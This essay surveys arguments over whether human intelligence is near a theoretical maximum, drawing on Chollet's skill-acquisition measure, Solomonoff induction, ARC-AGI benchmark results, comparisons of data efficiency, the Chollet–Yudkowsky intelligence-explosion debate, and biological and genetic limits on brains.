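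People also handle some highly structured problems badly. In the travelling salesman problem, they are fairly good at finding a short route by eye. But Chollet points out that when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the very simple method of always going next to the farthest unvisited city. Yampolskiy mentions programs that can estimate a person's age, sex and smoking status from an image of the retina. Doctors had looked at such images for decades without knowing that they could reveal this. So LeCun is right that we have blind spots, although people discovered this one by building a tool.

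He also suspects there are much larger ones. Physicists describe a gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and treat the detailed motion of its molecules as heat. LeCun thinks this motion may have strong structure that we aren't equipped to perceive. This may be true, but until somebody finds such structure, the idea is open to Deutsch's complaint that people could say the same about anything.

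Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn, and he considers people without computers. To show that a task is beyond humans, he proposes estimating how long an average person would need to learn it. If the estimate is more than 120 years, he counts the task as one no human can learn, even if a fast computer needs only seconds. Humans are clearly not general by this standard. But the standard treats learning slowly as being unable to learn, and it doesn't account for people's ability to divide work among themselves and pass it on.

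Yampolskiy also says that most people can't multiply 317 by 913, but like Turing's clerk, they could do it with only paper and a method. LeCun's conclusion is much stronger for an unaided person with a deadline than for a civilisation with laboratories and computers.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI researchers stop aiming for general intelligence and aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. A system would have this if it could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns new skills rather than by testing it on a list of skills, because the list would never be complete.

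They want a goal that is achievable, consistent and measurable, and think existing definitions of AGI each fail at least one of these tests. Hassabis, for example, has described AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. They reply that a definition based on humans isn't general. They also reject defining AGI as the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments, because no system with finite resources could do this well. That definition is close to what Hassabis means by universal intelligence.

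The paper also answers his point about Turing machines. LeCun had conceded in December that brains are approximately Turing-complete, but the paper questions even that. It argues that even if they are, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny part of the space of possible problems. It predicts that the best AI systems will be specialists too, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and says a system that also had to fold laundry would be unlikely to match it.

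Their proposed goal is still very broad. Many people would call a machine general if it could learn to beat humans at every human task and then go on to others. The proposal mainly shifts the focus from what a system can do now to how fast it can learn, which is also the basis of Chollet's definition of intelligence. LeCun made a similar point in May 2026 when he paraphrased the psychologist Jean Piaget, saying that intelligence is "what you do when you don't know" (quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*).

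Speed of learning is a sensible measure, but it depends on which tasks one includes. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no system learns better than any other on average over all possible tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only tasks with "utility", but they leave others to decide what utility means. They also don't measure how fast people or machines learn, so their paper can't show how much faster than a human a system could learn.

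## The view that humans already learn almost as efficiently as possible

François Chollet argued in a series of posts on X in March 2026 that learning efficiency has an upper limit and that clever people are already close to it. The essay *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, on the blog Noahpinion, quotes the posts at length. Chollet wrote that people wrongly think of intelligence as an unlimited quantity, like height, and so imagine that a future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly spherical.

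Chollet wrote that smart humans "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet" as individuals, but he didn't estimate how far below it they are. He also expected machines to have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, though he thought people could get most of these benefits from external tools. His claim is therefore compatible with machines that perform far better than people.

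Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would be catastrophic, agree in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* that intelligence isn't a single number. But they still think there are levels of it that AI hasn't reached, and they disagree with him about how close humans already are to learning as efficiently as possible.

### What the ratio measures

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency". He objected to judging a system by its skill alone, because a developer can make a system skilled by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program may have acquired its skill in some other way.

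In simplified form, his definition is:

intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of (S × G) / (P + E)

S is the skill the learner reaches. G is generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the task goes beyond what the learner met in practice. P is priors, the relevant knowledge the learner started with, and E is the relevant experience it took in while learning.

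Suppose two people learn a card game and both reach a skill of 0.8, where 1 is perfect play. Half of what they face in the final test is new to them, so G is 0.5, and both started with 20 units of useful knowledge. Their intelligence is skill times G, divided by the sum of starting knowledge and experience. The first person needed 20 units of experience and scores 0.4/40 = 0.01. The second needed 60 and scores 0.4/80 = 0.005, so the second is half as intelligent by this measure. A program trained on the right move for every possible position scores zero, however well it plays, because nothing in the test is new to it.

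The ratio has a ceiling because experience contains limited information. Someone who has drawn three balls from a bag can't work out the colours of all the rest, however clever she is. The Noahpinion essay suggests that people may have approached the theoretical maximum in a few abilities, such as finding patterns in scarce data. It describes the mathematician Terence Tao as superhuman at mathematics but only fairly smart about where to get lunch. The essay also quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable.

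They may be right about elections, but nobody can predict a fair die either, and that doesn't show that people learn physics as quickly as possible. Judging how close humans are to the limit in general requires a standard for the best possible learner.

### Solomonoff induction

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell interprets Chollet's limit as Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. The quoted posts don't mention it, but it is the usual candidate for a theoretical optimum.

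In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky compares several ways to predict a coin. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is excellent for one particular coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession adapts to the coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which is 5/6 after four heads and no tails. But it ignores the order of the tosses. If the sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, the rule settles on a one-third chance of heads, while a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every toss.

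Solomonoff induction can find any pattern that a computer program could produce. It starts with all programs that print 0s and 1s and gives each program a weight of 2^-n, where n is its length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations count most. The programs are written in a code that keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. As each digit arrives, the method discards every program that failed to predict it. It then predicts the next digit by comparing the total weight of the remaining programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1.

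If the shortest program that prints the whole sequence is K bits long, this method makes at most K mistakes. For a 1,000-bit program, that is at most 1,000 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on for ever. Whenever the vote is wrong, the programs that voted for the wrong digit hold at least half of the voting weight, and the method discards them all. After m mistakes, at most 2^-m of weight is left. The shortest program is never wrong, so its weight of 2^-K always remains. Therefore 2^-K can't be more than 2^-m, which means m can't be more than K. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for data with a random element.

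No computer can run this method. If one could, the programmer from the previous section could run it and write down the opposite of each prediction. Her sequence would come from a program of finite length, yet the method would get every digit wrong, which the bound rules out.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. In 2007 they condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Chollet's paper recounts. Their formal measure, universal intelligence, is:

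universal intelligence = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^-K × V

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description about 1/1,000,000. The agent with the highest possible score, Hutter's AIXI, plans its actions using a form of Solomonoff induction and is also uncomputable. Unlike Chollet's ratio, this measure doesn't penalise an agent for built-in knowledge.

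These results support Chollet's claim that a limit exists, but they don't establish how near humans are to it, partly because nobody can run the ideal learner on a task and compare its score with a person's. Researchers could show that humans are below the limit by finding a better learner, but failing to find one wouldn't show that humans have reached it.

Another difficulty is that K depends on the choice of programming language. Switching languages can change K by up to a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters when there are a million observations, but it can decide the answer to a puzzle with three examples, which is the kind of problem on which human learning looks most impressive.

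Any real learner also has limited time and memory, so the best a physical system could do might be far below Solomonoff induction. Humans could be close to that physical limit or far from it. Hector Zenil of King's College London uses the ideal itself as his standard. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he defines a superintelligence as a system that is flawless at abstraction and at predicting whatever is predictable. Humans fall short of this definition, as would any machine that ever made a mistake.

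### Puzzles that people find easy

Chollet's 2019 paper introduced a test of learning efficiency called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet told Patel in 2024 that the puzzles require only what a four- or five-year-old knows, and that each one is new, so having memorised the internet doesn't help much. Towell puts the human score at about 85% and accepts it as evidence that people learn efficiently.

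In the same interview, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. Models have since passed that mark. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5%. In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, Chollet calls this first version, ARC-AGI-1, the most basic test of problem-solving in unfamiliar situations. He thinks passing it is little evidence of how close a system is to human intelligence.

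ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but harder puzzles. According to another of Willison's posts, Chollet predicted in December 2024 that a smart person with no training would score over 95% on it. Members of the public tested by the foundation scored 60% on average, although at least two people had solved each puzzle. The two figures could both be right, since Chollet was talking about smart people, but that would mean that people differ a great deal in the ability the test measures, and that the average person isn't near the limit of that ability.

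The foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that the player has to work out while playing, in March 2026. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best models passed the existing tests easily but scored below 1% on this one. People could solve every game. Chollet said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards general intelligence.

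The rise took six months. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. That harness used features OpenAI designed to manage the information the model works with as it plays. The 62.7% came from a standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair comparison between companies.

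OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web objected in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026), and the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra was a general intelligence. On Chollet's own account of intelligence, the higher score may be more relevant. He treats memory as separate from intelligence, since people can use a notebook, and a harness that tracks earlier moves does a similar job. But OpenAI's engineers designed the harness more carefully than most players would design their own notes.

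Neither score shows that Astra learns as efficiently as a person. They measure how it played after training, and Chollet's formula would also count everything it had learned beforehand. But the earlier scores didn't show that humans were near a limit either. In half a year, the gap between machines and people shrank from almost the whole scale to about a third of it or to nothing, depending on the score, while human learning stayed the same. A test on which people can get everything right also can't give a better learner a higher score.

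### What a child hears and what a model reads

The amount of data machines need is better evidence of human efficiency. Patel's essay *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words) by adulthood. Developers train the leading language models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times as much as a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times as much. Patel's figure for people is rough, but even a tenfold error would leave a very large gap.

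One objection is that people also benefit from billions of years of evolution. Patel replies that evolution can't have stored a trained mind in the genome, because the genome is only about 3 gigabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, about three-quarters of a gigabyte, since it has about 3 billion letters and each takes two bits.

This allows a rough comparison in Chollet's terms. If each token carries 17 bits, enough to pick one out of a list of 100,000, then 200 million tokens carry 3.4 billion bits. Counting the whole genome as prior knowledge brings the human total to 9.4 billion. A model trained on ten trillion tokens has received 170 trillion bits, about 18,000 times as much. Evolution didn't give us the equivalent of all that text, though it may have given us a very good way of learning, as Patel suspects.

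The comparison leaves out what people see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that including these could bring the human total to between tens and hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, the same model has had only 100 times as much data as a person. He argues that sensory data can't be what makes humans smart, because blind people and deaf people are as generally intelligent as everyone else. Their example shows that people can do without either sight or hearing, but not that they could do without both, along with touch and movement, so the true gap is uncertain by a factor of hundreds.

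A third objection is that bigger models need less data, and the brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as the largest models have parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Patel tests this with a formula from the Chinchilla paper, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It gives a model's prediction error as:

error = a constant + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. When developers divide their computing budget optimally, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. In an infinitely large model the parameter term disappears, so the data term can become 1.82 times as large without increasing the total error. Since the exponent on D is only 0.28, D can shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that people must be on a different curve. *llm catapult*, an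 essay on the writer Gwern's website, also lists the data gap among the puzzles that current theories of AI don't explain.

But humans and language models learn different things from their data. A model learns facts about law, medicine and chemistry in dozens of languages, which no person could match, so in Chollet's formula the two differ in skill as well as experience. Patel has a better comparison for this purpose. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers, and a student might try a textbook problem once or twice. Developers make a model attempt a single practice problem hundreds or thousands of times, even though it has already read most of the internet.

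People therefore probably learn much more efficiently than today's models, but this comparison doesn't show how close people are to the limit. If the models' efficiency is 1 and ours is 10,000, the limit could be 11,000 or ten billion. Chollet would have better evidence if learners with very different designs kept improving and all levelled off near the human level, or if the fastest human learners all learned at nearly the same rate, as the best sprinters run at nearly the same speed. The spread of scores on ARC-AGI-2 suggests that learning rates vary more than that, at least among people in general.

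### Notebooks and working memory

Harald Striepe's objection to Egan's notebook also applies to Chollet's claim that people can borrow the machines' other advantages. Towell thinks a person can relate only about seven things to one another at once, and that a notebook adds storage without raising that number. Someone could write down 500 quantities and look up any of them but would still have to think about them a few at a time, so he believes they would miss any pattern that exists only in all 500 together. His example is protein folding, in which thousands of parts of a molecule affect one another's positions. People with supercomputers tried to predict protein shapes for decades before AlphaFold succeeded.

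Some patterns of this kind are easy to handle one piece at a time. Suppose a lamp with 500 switches is on whenever an odd number of them are up. Knowing 499 of the switches is no more help in predicting the lamp than knowing none. Yet a child can work out whether the lamp is on by going down the row and keeping track only of whether the number of up switches so far is odd or even. AlphaFold's calculations also consist of small steps that a person with enough time could carry out on paper.

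Discovering the rule for the lamp from examples would be much harder. No switch or small group of switches would show any connection with the light, so somebody who could compare only a few at a time would see no pattern. She would have to think of the rule first and then check it. Towell's objection is therefore weak as a claim about what people can compute with a notebook, but much stronger as a claim about what they notice. Noticing patterns is part of learning, so if a small working memory makes a person miss patterns in her experience, she gets less skill from it and her conversion ratio is lower. Chollet can't then set working memory aside as a separate advantage of machines.

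### The argument about an intelligence explosion

Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, written long before he compared intelligence to a ball, argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at designing AI would build a better one, and so on until AIs far surpassed us. His main reason was that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and a clever child who grew up in the jungle would never learn to read. He thought our environment, not our brains, now limits what we can achieve.

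This argument differs from the one about the ball. In 2017 he held that a much better brain would achieve little more than ours, whereas in 2026 he held that a brain could hardly learn much more efficiently than ours does. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. In the essay he also described human intelligence as specialised "in the problem of being human", and a mind specialised in that way could be far from the best possible learner.

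Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line. He agreed that any mind needs some experience to learn a new task, but pointed out that it may not need much. An AI that took three days to master an octopus's body, he argued, would hardly be held back. He added that people already cope with surroundings that evolution never prepared them for, including the Moon.

Chollet's most direct evidence that better brains achieve little concerned people with very high IQs. Mind Matters (2018) quotes him asking how many of the roughly 50,000 people alive with IQs of 170 or more would ever solve a problem a tenth as important as the one James Watson worked on. Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, reportedly had a much lower IQ. Chollet argued that if extra intelligence were so powerful, people with such high IQs would have solved the great outstanding problems by now.

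Yudkowsky replied that all humans have almost the same kind of brain. A complex new mental ability would need many genes to work together. If it needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to favour the combination. The cleverest people therefore have slightly better versions of the usual parts, and their abilities don't show what a different design would do. He noted that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, and nobody infers from this that humans can't. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it over centuries. His reply defeats the inference from human geniuses to a general limit, but neither example shows how much better than a human a general learner could be.

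Chollet also argued that no single AI could outdo civilisation at designing AI, since no human had ever designed anything smarter than himself. Yudkowsky cited *Kasparov versus the World*, a 1999 internet chess match, as a counterexample to the idea that a crowd always beats an individual. Garry Kasparov defeated thousands of players who chose their moves collectively, with advice from strong young players. Yudkowsky thought this showed how badly human brains combine when only speech and writing connect them. *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, objects that the team behind Anthropic's Claude has already built something that exceeds each of its members in many fields.

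The two also disagreed about speed. Chollet thought that science progresses at a steady rate despite ever more researchers and better tools, and he expected the same of AI. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this for recent science but blamed human institutions. He guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. A 50-fold gain would be enormous, and it wouldn't require anyone to learn more from each experiment. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a reply that shares some of Chollet's doubts about IQ, similarly argues that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were large enough and ran fast enough.

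## The view that evolution stopped far short of the maximum

Anyone who thinks that humans are near the maximum has to explain why evolution stopped there. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky think it stopped much nearer the minimum. In *Science AMA series*, a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Bostrom (2014) wrote that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thought we filled this niche because we got there first, not because we were ideally suited to it. He used the same words in his book *Superintelligence*, published that year.

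### The first species to get there

The argument depends on culture changing much faster than species evolve. Evolution usually takes thousands of generations to make a species noticeably cleverer, whereas people went from the first farms to the Moon landing in about 500. If starting a civilisation requires some minimum level of ability, and our ancestors rose slowly towards it, they would have started one before evolution could take them much higher, so we would now be only just above the minimum.

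But civilisation didn't follow at once. The oldest known skeletons much like ours are between about 200,000 and 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, cities about 5,000 or 6,000 years ago, and modern science about 400 years ago. The wait before farming was short compared with the roughly five million years over which our ancestors' brains grew, but it lasted at least 7,500 generations.

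The forum post *How minimal is our intelligence?* argues that the timing of the first cities depended more on climate and crops than on intelligence. A city needs grain that people can store for years. The Near East had an unusual variety of suitable grasses, but farming spread there only when the climate settled after the last glacial period. An earlier warm period lasted from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago. The post suggests that people did not take up farming then because they still relied on fish from African lakes and rivers for a fatty acid that the brain needs. They gained a gene that let them make it from other foods only about 80,000 years ago.

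The diet explanation is speculative, but the climate explanation has better support. People in the Near East, China and the Americas began farming independently within several thousand years of the end of the glacial period. A change in climate could have affected all of them, but it would be a strange coincidence if separate populations had all become clever enough to farm at about the same time.

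If the climate determined when civilisation began, humans may have been intelligent enough to start one long before, and may have been well above the minimum intelligence needed by the time they did. A somewhat less able species might also have started one eventually, with more trial and error. So "stupidest possible" is probably too strong, although we could still be fairly close to the minimum.

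Humans also appeared early in the time available for a technological species to evolve. *Implication of our technological species being first and early* counts from the first land animals, about 360 million years ago, and assumes that the Earth can support such life for another 1.3 billion years. We therefore arrived in the first 22% of the period. If a technological species needed ancestors like the early primates of 60 million years ago, the period starts with them and we arrived in the first 4.3%. This fits Bostrom's picture, since the first species to do something is unlikely to be the best that evolution could produce, but humans are only one case.

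A bigger gap in the argument is that it locates humans relative to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation but doesn't locate the maximum. Egan and Deutsch could accept everything so far and add that a species clever enough for civilisation is also clever enough to understand anything. Egan supposes a "General Intelligence Theorem" to this effect in his novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), and Yudkowsky criticises it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

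Yudkowsky was willing to believe that our ancestors had crossed important thresholds, but he doubted that such a young species was already 99% of the way over one, and thought 10% or 0.03% more likely. He found it even harder to believe that no big thresholds remained, because he could already think of abilities that people lack, such as running our minds on extra hardware, rewriting our own mental machinery, or following a very long chain of reasoning without error. His percentages are opinions that no measurement supports, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if the minimum ability needed to start a civilisation were also the maximum possible for any mind.

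He also considered a good argument on the other side. If our advantage over chimpanzees comes mostly from language and the knowledge it lets us pass on, a species can make that gain only once, and a species cleverer than ours might gain nothing comparable. Yudkowsky replied that we may have only begun to benefit from communication, since people can't copy a skill directly from one mind to another. He added that the printing press seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had. His opponents can still argue that going from no accumulated knowledge to a little matters more than going from a little to a lot, and nobody has good enough evidence to settle the question.

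### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His example is a simulated brain that runs 10,000 times as fast as a biological one and could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human and vastly cleverer, in the way humans are cleverer than chimpanzees or dolphins.

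Egan and Deutsch have no quarrel with the possibility of the first two, so their real disagreement with Bostrom is about quality.

Even here, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom argues that each of the three forms of superintelligence could invent the technology to create the other two, so in the long run all three can achieve the same things. He says humans can achieve them too, provided that we can eventually build some form of superintelligence. Neither this argument nor Deutsch's claim that people can always upgrade their own brains settles what people can understand without the upgrade.

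Of the ways to add brainpower, Yudkowsky expects more minds to help least, faster or larger minds to help more, and better-designed minds to help most. He favors speed over numbers because some work has to happen in order. Nobody could have invented the transistor before electricity was discovered, and hiring twice as many researchers wouldn't have removed that wait. Ten slow workers can't always do the job of one fast worker, who could do all of their jobs in turn.

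He illustrates differences in quality by pointing out that no number of chimpanzees could match the intellectual output of one human. But if our advantage comes mainly from language, the example is weak evidence about better-designed minds. Yudkowsky admits that his ranking is informal and that there is little solid data on how intelligence grows with brain size.

### What holds brains back

Evolution may have stopped where it did because bigger and better brains needed too much energy. For most of human history, a larger brain meant finding more food. The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The science writer Douglas Fox reports in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American) that it makes up 2% of our weight but uses 20% of the energy we consume at rest, and 65% in newborn babies.

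Childbirth also limits brain size, because a pelvis better suited to delivering babies with large heads is worse suited to walking upright. This could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size. But Yudkowsky doubts that it has kept brains at exactly their present size, because many people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived the birth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do.

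Even without these problems, larger brains would have trouble with their wiring. Neurons send signals along fibres called axons, and communication accounts for 80% of the energy used by the human cortex. Signals travel faster along thicker axons, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Doubling the speed would require an axon about four times as wide.

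Keeping signals on time in a larger brain requires axons that take up a much larger share of its volume. Suppose a brain doubled in length, width and height. Its signals would have to travel twice as far, so they would need to go twice as fast to arrive on time. Each long axon would need to be four times as wide and twice as long, and would take up 32 times as much space, while the brain as a whole would have only eight times as much. In real brains, axons thicken too little from smaller species to larger ones to prevent delays, but they still take up a growing share of the volume. Larger brains also divide into more specialised regions with few long connections between them. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi regards this as a way of coping with the wiring problem, not as a sign of greater intelligence.

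In most mammals, larger brains also have larger neurons. Jon Kaas and his colleagues found in 2007 that primates largely avoid this. A primate species with twice the brain mass of another has roughly twice as many neurons, whereas in rodents the same doubling adds only 60%. Scientific American gives humans 100 billion neurons in a 1.4-kilogram brain, although the more usual estimate is now about 85 billion. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a 45-kilogram brain.

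Evolution could instead have made neurons smaller and packed more of them into the same space, but physics limits how small they can be. A neuron fires when tiny valves in its membrane, called ion channels, let charged atoms through. Heat can make a channel open by accident. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference, but a thin axon has few, so one can set off a false signal. Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to work when they are about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often, but they would need more energy to open.

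Gerhard Roth, another neuroscientist, notes that honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but use the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and smell. This suggests that a good design evolved long ago and that there may be little left to improve. But Laughlin doubts that there is a fixed upper limit on what a brain can do, and expects diminishing returns instead.

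### A limit on neurons or a limit on intelligence

All these calculations concern brains made of living cells. *The limits of intelligence*, a LessWrong discussion of the article, points out that Fox asked how clever an animal could have evolved to be, not how clever a machine made of different materials might be. A computer's size isn't limited by the width of a pelvis, and it can use 20 million watts. Engineers can also start again with different parts, while evolution has to modify existing ones. Fox quotes a biologist who compares evolution to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts.

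Yudkowsky estimates how much faster physics would let a mind run. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at between 1 and 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Physics leaves similar room for improvement in energy efficiency. An operation that irreversibly changes one bit needs at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 such operations a second.

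If the brain has 10^14 synapses, each active about once a second, its power supply could in principle support about 70 million operations for each signal that crosses a synapse. A machine could think a million times as fast on the same power, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds, and still have about 70 operations for each signal. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, but physics doesn't seem to rule it out, and the human brain is far from the maximum speed.

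The physical case for better quality is less direct. Wiring limits how much information distant parts of a brain can share, which may affect what ideas a person can have as well as how quickly they have them. Edward Bullmore and his colleagues measured brain activity in 29 healthy people and found that those with the fastest and most direct communication between regions had the best working memory. If a small working memory causes people to miss patterns, as Towell argues, a machine with looser limits on its wiring might notice things that we don't. But the study was small and compared only ordinary people, so it can't show how much looser limits would help.

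### Had selection reached a balance?

Given the drawbacks of a larger brain, evolution may instead have stopped at a point where any gain in one ability would have caused a greater loss elsewhere. If better memory or concentration were purely an advantage, and a small change in brain chemistry could provide it, we would expect evolution to have made that change already.

Concentration is one ability that people can have too much of. Suppose someone is picking berries from bushes that are five minutes' walk apart. If she spends one minute at each bush, she picks 45% of its berries every six minutes, or 7.5% of a bush per minute. If she spends three minutes, she picks 83% every eight minutes, or about 10.4% per minute. If she spends ten minutes, she picks nearly all the berries but averages only 6.7% per minute. A drug that made her stay longer would help her if she tended to leave after one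 minute, but harm her if she already stayed for three.

The effects of real drugs fit this pattern. In one experiment, modafinil, which keeps people alert, improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of those with higher IQs. Amphetamines helped people who did badly on a word-association task but impaired those who did well. An improvement in one ability can also make another worse. The psychologist Alexander Luria described a man named Shereshevskii, whose memory had no clear limits but who was bad at recognising faces, because he remembered every change of expression and so the same face kept looking different to him. People with a large working memory often fail to notice when somebody nearby says their name at a party.

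These examples are good evidence that more of a mental ability isn't always better, but weaker evidence that humans are near the maximum for reasoning. The balance evolution reaches depends on how many surviving children each change produces, not on how well people do physics. Many of the drawbacks were also specific to life before farming. Most people now have enough food for a brain that uses more energy, and surgeons can deliver babies with large heads. A drug is also a crude intervention in a finished brain, so we can learn little from its side effects about what a different design could do.

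Yudkowsky uses economics to argue that greater intelligence was still worth the energy it used during most of human evolution. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking were nearly worthless, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy for something else, such as its immune system. But our ancestors' brains grew about fourfold as they became more efficient, so extra thinking must have been worth the extra food.

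Yudkowsky accepts that evolution may have stopped strongly favouring larger brains more recently, judging from the brains of Neanderthals. This could be because larger brains stopped producing better thinking, or because better thinking stopped producing more children. He notes that the mathematician John von Neumann, often described as the cleverest person who ever lived, had only one child. Only the first explanation would mean that humans were near a limit on intelligence.

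James Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, argues that social life keeps animal intelligence below a fixed ceiling. Cleverer primates are better at cheating one another, and cheating is harder in a small group, so their groups stay small. Baboons live in groups of up to a couple of hundred, while chimpanzees rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. *Limits to Learning* similarly notes that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and apes, on separate branches of the tree of life, have all reached roughly the same level of intelligence.

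Miles argues that humans broke through this ceiling when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas. Culture then held groups together, allowing them to grow to thousands or millions of people. But he thinks natural selection had nothing left to act on after that, so humans stayed at the level they had reached. He concludes that any intelligent aliens will also have an average IQ of about 100.

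This last claim is confused, because the people who design IQ tests set the average at 100 and could do the same for any species. Culture also doesn't end selection, which continues as long as inherited differences affect how many children people have. Even if Miles is right about selection, his account doesn't put humans near the maximum. If evolution stopped when culture began, it stopped at the lowest level of intelligence that allows culture, which is almost exactly what Bostrom says. Miles also discusses only minds that evolve naturally, so his argument places no limit on machines.

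### How much room the genes leave

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu tries to estimate how much more intelligent people could be with the genetic variants that already exist. He begins with studies of twins, siblings and adopted children, in which relatives' test scores are similar roughly in proportion to how many genes they share. This suggests that most genetic effects simply add up. He infers that about 10,000 variants affect intelligence, and that most of the rarer versions slightly lower it.

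Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and that 10% of people carry the unfavourable version of any given one. The average person then has 1,000 unfavourable versions. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30, so about two-thirds of people have between 970 and 1,030. Hsu guesses that von Neumann was six standard deviations above average, so he would still have had about 820. A person with none would be 1,000/30, or about 33, standard deviations above average.

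Hsu himself gives a figure of about 100 standard deviations. He gets this by ignoring how common each version is, which amounts to assuming that half of all people have the unfavourable one. But he estimated that only 10 to 20% of people have the rarer versions, which gives a range of 33 to 50 standard deviations. Even 33 would mean an IQ of about 600. It is hard to say what that would involve, because an IQ score is a rank. Six standard deviations above average is about one person in a billion, and beyond that there is nobody to compare with.

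The number of variants is also uncertain. Hsu estimated it by comparing the genomes of several thousand people in pairs, and found about 40 more genetic differences for each standard deviation separating a pair in ability. The random noise in his data was between 50 and 100 differences, larger than the signal, so he treats 10,000 mainly as a rough upper limit. If there were only 2,500 variants, the room for improvement would be half as large.

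The weakest assumption is that the effects would keep adding up. Hsu has a good explanation of why they add up among living people. Most unfavourable versions are rare, so one person seldom carries two that interact. But this explanation applies to removing a few from an ordinary genome, and we can't infer from it what would happen if we removed the last of a thousand.

In discussing mutations, AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this doesn't mean that adding a random part would make it better. If most of Hsu's variants are small faults, a person without them would have a human brain with nothing broken. That brain might be much better than von Neumann's, or removing faults might help less and less as fewer remained.

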